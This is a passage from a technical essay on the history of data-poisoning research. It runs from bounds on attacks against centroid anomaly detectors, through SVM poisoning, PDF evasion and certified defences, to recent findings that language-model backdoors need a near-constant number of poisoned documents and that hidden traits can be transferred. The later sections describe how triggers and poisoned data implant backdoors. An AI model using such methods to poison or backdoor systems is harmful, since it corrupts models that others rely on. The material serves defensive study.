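They tested the predicted critical shares by simulating attacks on an average-out detector for two of the exploits. For the WebDAV exploit, the farthest from the sphere, the attack failed when the attacker controlled 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 percent; the prediction was 15.2. For the ALT-N exploit, the closest, it failed at 4.5 percent and succeeded at 6 percent; the prediction was 5.5. The lower predictions for $\alpha = 0.005$ also fall within these ranges. Kloft and Laskov had already called the first result "surprisingly tight" in 2010. The predictions agree well with the simulations, but the simulations covered only two of the 20 exploits.

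The simulations can't show that a share just below the critical one is safe, because the theorem limits only the expected displacement. The actual displacement fluctuates, and the attacker has to reach the target only once. With a window of 1,000 and 14 percent of the traffic, the random order of arrivals alone makes the displacement fluctuate around 0.163 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The target of 0.18 is less than two standard deviations away, so a patient attacker may well reach it eventually. Variation in the normal data adds to these fluctuations.

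Kloft and Laskov prove that the variance approaches zero, but only as the window and the number of arrivals both grow. For this example, their bound still allows a standard deviation of 0.026 after a very long attack. They tested the theorem on artificial data with a window of 100,000, for which the fluctuations are about ten times smaller than for 1,000. The average of ten runs closely followed the predicted curve. An operator with a small window should leave a margin below the critical share.

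### Drift and a clean start

The most serious objection to these theorems is that they assume normal data don't change, although such changes are the reason for using a finite window. If the data never changed, the operator could train the detector once and switch off learning, which would make poisoning impossible.

In the recursion, if the mean of the normal data moves $m$ radii towards the exploit, the normal points pull the centre back to the new mean instead of $c_0$, and the ceiling becomes $m + \nu/(1-\nu)$. A shift of only 0.05 radii would lower the critical share for the WebDAV exploit from 15.2 to 11.4 percent. A shift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder, but an attacker who watches the traffic can wait for a favourable one. The experiments don't test this, because Kloft and Laskov sampled the normal requests at random from the ten days of traffic, which removes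 any change over time.

Drift also interferes with the safeguard, because a legitimate change in the traffic can raise the false alarm rate just as an attack does. The detector then returns to its earlier state, which fits the new traffic even worse. To avoid this, the operator would need to tell legitimate changes from malicious ones, and later research suggests that this is difficult. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who insert misleading data during a genuine change, and reports that the usual statistical tests for drift are not robust to poisoning. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that common drift detection methods can miss drift entirely if it follows certain patterns.

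The theorem with the safeguard also assumes that normal data are symmetric around $c_0$ along the line towards the exploit. Otherwise, resetting the detector could itself move the centre towards the target. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that the symmetry assumption can fail with some kernel functions, but argue that their bounds were still accurate in practice. However, their attack simulations used a linear kernel, so they didn't test the kernels for which they say the assumption can fail.

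Finally, the analysis assumes that the radius and the initial data are safe. But no sphere exists yet to exclude outlying points from the initial data. If the operator computes the first mean from 1,000 unchecked points, a single point 100 radii away moves it by 0.1 radii, more than half the displacement needed for any of the 20 exploits. Adjusting requests for length, as Kloft and Laskov did, limits how far away a point can be, but an attacker who contributes to the initial data can still start with an advantage that the theorems don't account for.

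## What later research kept and changed

The theorems about the centroid detector rely on the fact that a new point moves a mean by a known amount in a known direction. Most learning algorithms respond to a new training point in more complicated ways. When Laskov and others studied those algorithms, they still assumed a well-informed attacker and searched for the best attack, but they no longer had a bound on the damage.

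### Poisoning support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples of two classes and draws a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied an attacker who adds a point $x_c$ to the training data, with a label of the attacker's choice. The attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, and wants the retrained SVM to do as badly as possible on a separate set of examples $x_k$ with labels $y_k = \pm 1$:

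$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_{k} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr).$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM's score after training on the poisoned data. A term is positive when an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

The attacker copies a point from one class and flips the copy's label. They calculate how the SVM would change if this point moved slightly, move it a small step in the direction that increases the sum fastest, retrain, and repeat until the sum stops growing. This finds a local maximum, and a more damaging point may exist elsewhere, so the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. For some SVMs the sum can grow without limit, so the attack has to stop when the point moves too far from the data. The centroid detector imposes such a limit itself by discarding distant points.

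Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also addressed a weakness of earlier attacks on kernel methods, including Kloft and Laskov's 2010 attack. With a nonlinear kernel, those attacks gave the best attack point only in the transformed space (the feature space), where it may not correspond to any real input. Their attack takes the gradient of the kernel with respect to the input, so the attacker can adjust the input directly, such as the pixels of an image. For spam, the attacker would still have to turn the resulting list of numbers into a message, a problem the paper leaves open.

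In the main experiment, SVMs learned to tell apart two handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0) from 100 training images. In the runs shown, adding a single attack image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. Flipping the image's label caused part of the increase, and altering the image caused the rest. The attack image was only about 1 percent of the training data, but the training set was tiny and the effect varied a lot between runs. These SVMs were linear, and the only test of nonlinear kernels used artificial two-dimensional data. The attacker also needs control over the label, which a spammer doesn't have if users label the mail.

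### Goal, knowledge and capability

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cited Kloft and Laskov's 2010 paper but not the 2009 one. A year later, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) directly credited the 2009 paper with the idea that the attacker's goal should be a utility function to maximise. Laskov was one of the 2013 paper's eight authors, so the credit is not independent evidence of influence.

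The paper describes an attacker by their goal, their knowledge of the system and their capability to change data. It concerns evasion, in which the attacker disguises a malicious file after training. Here the utility function affects the result. An attacker who only wanted to cross the classifier's boundary would stop just beyond it, and the defender could catch the file again by adjusting the threshold slightly. The attacker in the paper instead makes the classifier's suspicion score $g(x)$ as low as possible, while staying within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original file $x^0$:

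$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}.$$

Biggio and colleagues tested evasion attacks on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to get past a linear SVM with a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent. Attackers who had neither the classifier nor its training data did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files, labeled with the real classifier's answers, and attacking that. Secrecy about the exact model offered little protection, which supports Laskov and Kloft's choice of a fully informed attacker.

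The same description of the attacker soon spread to other work, such as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). *Wild Patterns* (2018), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, presents it as a general threat model. An analyst specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then looks for the permitted manipulation that maximises the attacker's objective. This closely matches the first three of the 2009 paper's four steps. But Biggio and Roli trace their model to the attack taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues and to later extensions, mostly by their own group. Of these similarities, only the utility function has a documented link to Laskov and Kloft.

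Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve in place of the fourth step, the bound. The curve plots a classifier's accuracy against the strength of the attack. They describe attacks with full knowledge as giving "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance, but these bounds hold only if nobody can find a better attack, and their own history includes a counterexample. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear PDF detector succeeded for only 0.025 percent of malicious files. That attack was suited to linear classifiers, but the gradient attack they published with Biggio later that year also worked on nonlinear ones. Laskov's own work had thus produced an example of what he and Kloft had argued, that experiments cannot establish security.

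Biggio and Roli's history has 125 references, but the 2009 paper isn't among them. It cites Kloft and Laskov's 2010 and 2012 papers only as "exemplary attacks" on centroid detectors, alongside the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues. It doesn't mention that the 2010 and 2012 papers also proved limits on those attacks.

### The German project's assessment

The 2010 and 2012 papers are also among the selected publications of a German research project that ran from 2009 to 2014. Laskov was an author of all ten publications on the list, which again omits the 2009 paper. But the project aimed to develop a method for measuring the security of learning algorithms, which was very close to that paper's aim. The project's closing summary is in *Machine Learning Methods for Information Security* (2014), a record kept by DFG, the German research foundation that funded the project.

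According to the summary, the researchers could prove strict upper bounds on an attack's progress for simple algorithms such as centroid anomaly detection, provided the attacker faced certain constraints. For most mainstream algorithms, they instead found efficient attacks, some of which worked in realistic conditions with limited information.

The summary is more optimistic about practical security applications, where it recommends careful design of the features that a detector measures. A malicious PDF must keep some of its structure to work, and detectors that used this structure separated malicious from harmless files very well. The summary concludes that good features make evasion "a formidable task". This conclusion comes from experiments, so a better attack could overturn it, as happened with the 0.025 percent result. For poisoning, the critical share gives a more precise reason to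 design features carefully, because it rises with the exploit's distance from the normal data.

### The return of upper bounds

Upper bounds returned as certified defences, which come with a limit on the damage that any attack within the model can do. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) considered a defender who discards training points outside an acceptable region and an attacker who adds $\varepsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones. The learner's loss on new data should be close to its loss on the clean training data, and adding poisoned points can only increase the total loss, because losses are never negative. The bound is therefore the largest total loss that the attacker can force with acceptable points, even after the learner has fitted the combined data as well as it can. It is approximate because it assumes that the training data represent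 new data well and that the filter removes few important clean points.

This attacker chooses all the poison before training begins. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analysed one who watches an online learner and adapts. Each incoming point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability, as in Kloft and Laskov's model. Without the random noise that Bose and colleagues add as a defence, their rule for estimating a mean is

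$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\, z_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current estimate and $z_t$ the new point. With $\eta = 1/n$, this is exactly the average-out update. Bose and colleagues don't cite Laskov and Kloft. They write that all the certified work they know of concerns static attackers, although Kloft and Laskov's 2010 theorem covers an attacker who sees the centre before choosing each point.

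The new method is much more general, however. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the damage when the learner is in state $\theta$, and choose any function $\lambda(\theta)$. If $\theta'$ is the next state, the attacker's long-run average damage is at most

$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\; \Bigl\{\, \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta) \,\Bigr\},$$

where the attacker can choose any permitted point $z$. The reason is that over a long attack, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ average out to zero. Adding them to the damage leaves the average unchanged, and an average can't exceed the largest possible value. Every $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so the analyst can search for one that makes the bound low. Nobody has to find the best attack. The bound also covers attackers who give up progress now for more progress later, the possibility that Kloft and Laskov found too hard to analyse for nearest-out.

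The average-out detector is a good test case. Suppose it accepts all normal points, the damage is the displacement $D$, and $\lambda = nD/(1-\nu)$. In one step, $D$ rises on average by at most $\nu/n - (1-\nu)D/n$, so $\lambda$ rises on average by at most $\nu/(1-\nu) - D$. Adding the damage $D$ to this bound gives $\nu/(1-\nu)$, which is Kloft and Laskov's ceiling.

Bose and colleagues require attack points to lie within a fixed distance of the true mean, whereas the centroid detector's sphere moves with its centre. With a fixed sphere, the same calculation limits the mean's displacement to $\nu$ radii instead of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. The WebDAV exploit would then need 17.9 percent of the traffic instead of 15.2 percent, and an attacker who sent all the traffic could move the mean by only one radius. But a fixed sphere can't adjust to legitimate changes in the data. Bose and colleagues assume that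 honest data come from an unchanging distribution, so their certificates share the main weakness of the earlier theorems.

They computed certificates for estimating means in 20 dimensions and for linear classifiers. The classifiers distinguished pairs of image categories from three standard collections, with the attacker supplying 1 to 5 percent of the data. Losses under the attacks they tried stayed below the certificates, so the true worst case lies between the two. They also certified a simple linear model that rates the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They left deep networks that learn from human feedback to future work.

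Other recent work on data that arrive over time has similar limits. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) considers learners that learn tasks one after another. It concludes that only some kinds of attack may be possible to defend against, and analyses its guarantees against frequent, bounded attacks for linear models. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) derives an upper bound for a regression used to speed up data lookup, but leaves open how much an attacker loses by not knowing future updates.

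Certificates for ordinary training on a fixed dataset have advanced further. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers attackers who know the model's architecture, starting values, data and settings, which is even more than Laskov and Kloft assumed. Earlier certificates for neural networks relied on approximations, so they could fail to certify a secure model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) solves this problem for standard training procedures with a method that certifies a model if and only if no attack of the specified kind can succeed.

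*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to language models. These certificates give the number of training examples an attacker would have to modify to make a model produce a particular harmful output. By this measure, training on example answers is substantially more secure than training on people's preferences between answers. The certificates count examples, whereas Kloft and Laskov, like Bose and colleagues, limit the attacker's share of the data.

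### Share or absolute number

For language models, it matters a great deal whether poisoned data is measured as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. To create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which the trigger preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, even though those documents made up a much smaller share of the largest model's training data than of the smallest's.

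Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. In experiments with fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack. Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure these attacks in absolute numbers.

The contrast with the centroid detector probably comes from the effect of clean data. Normal points pull the detector's centre back, but a clean document without the trigger does little to weaken the learned association between the trigger and the gibberish that follows it.

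Although 250 poisoned documents were enough, a cleverer attacker might need fewer. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive safety training.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even help the attacker. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, a copy fine-tuned on the mixture responded in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael. They attribute this to the contrast that the clean lists provide. If every example mentions Michael, little in the training data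 connects the hidden trait with the name.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30 percent were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were, so the number of poisoned lists alone does not determine the effect. Clarke and colleagues found that the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data is available. The kind of clean data matters too, since unrelated instructions weakened the effect.

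An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general may face a different constraint. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, was roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where $C$ and $a$ depended on the model's size and the length of training. This only weakly suggests that the share is the natural unit for such attacks, because each comparison held the amount of training text fixed, so the share and the number of corrupted words rose together.

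The 2009 framework can accommodate a limit on the attacker stated as either a share of the training data or a number of examples, but for a backdoor in a language model, the share alone can be badly misleading. Earlier work on poisoning the initial training of language models assumed an attacker controlling 0.1 percent of the data. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used, roughly 600 times as many as their attack needed.
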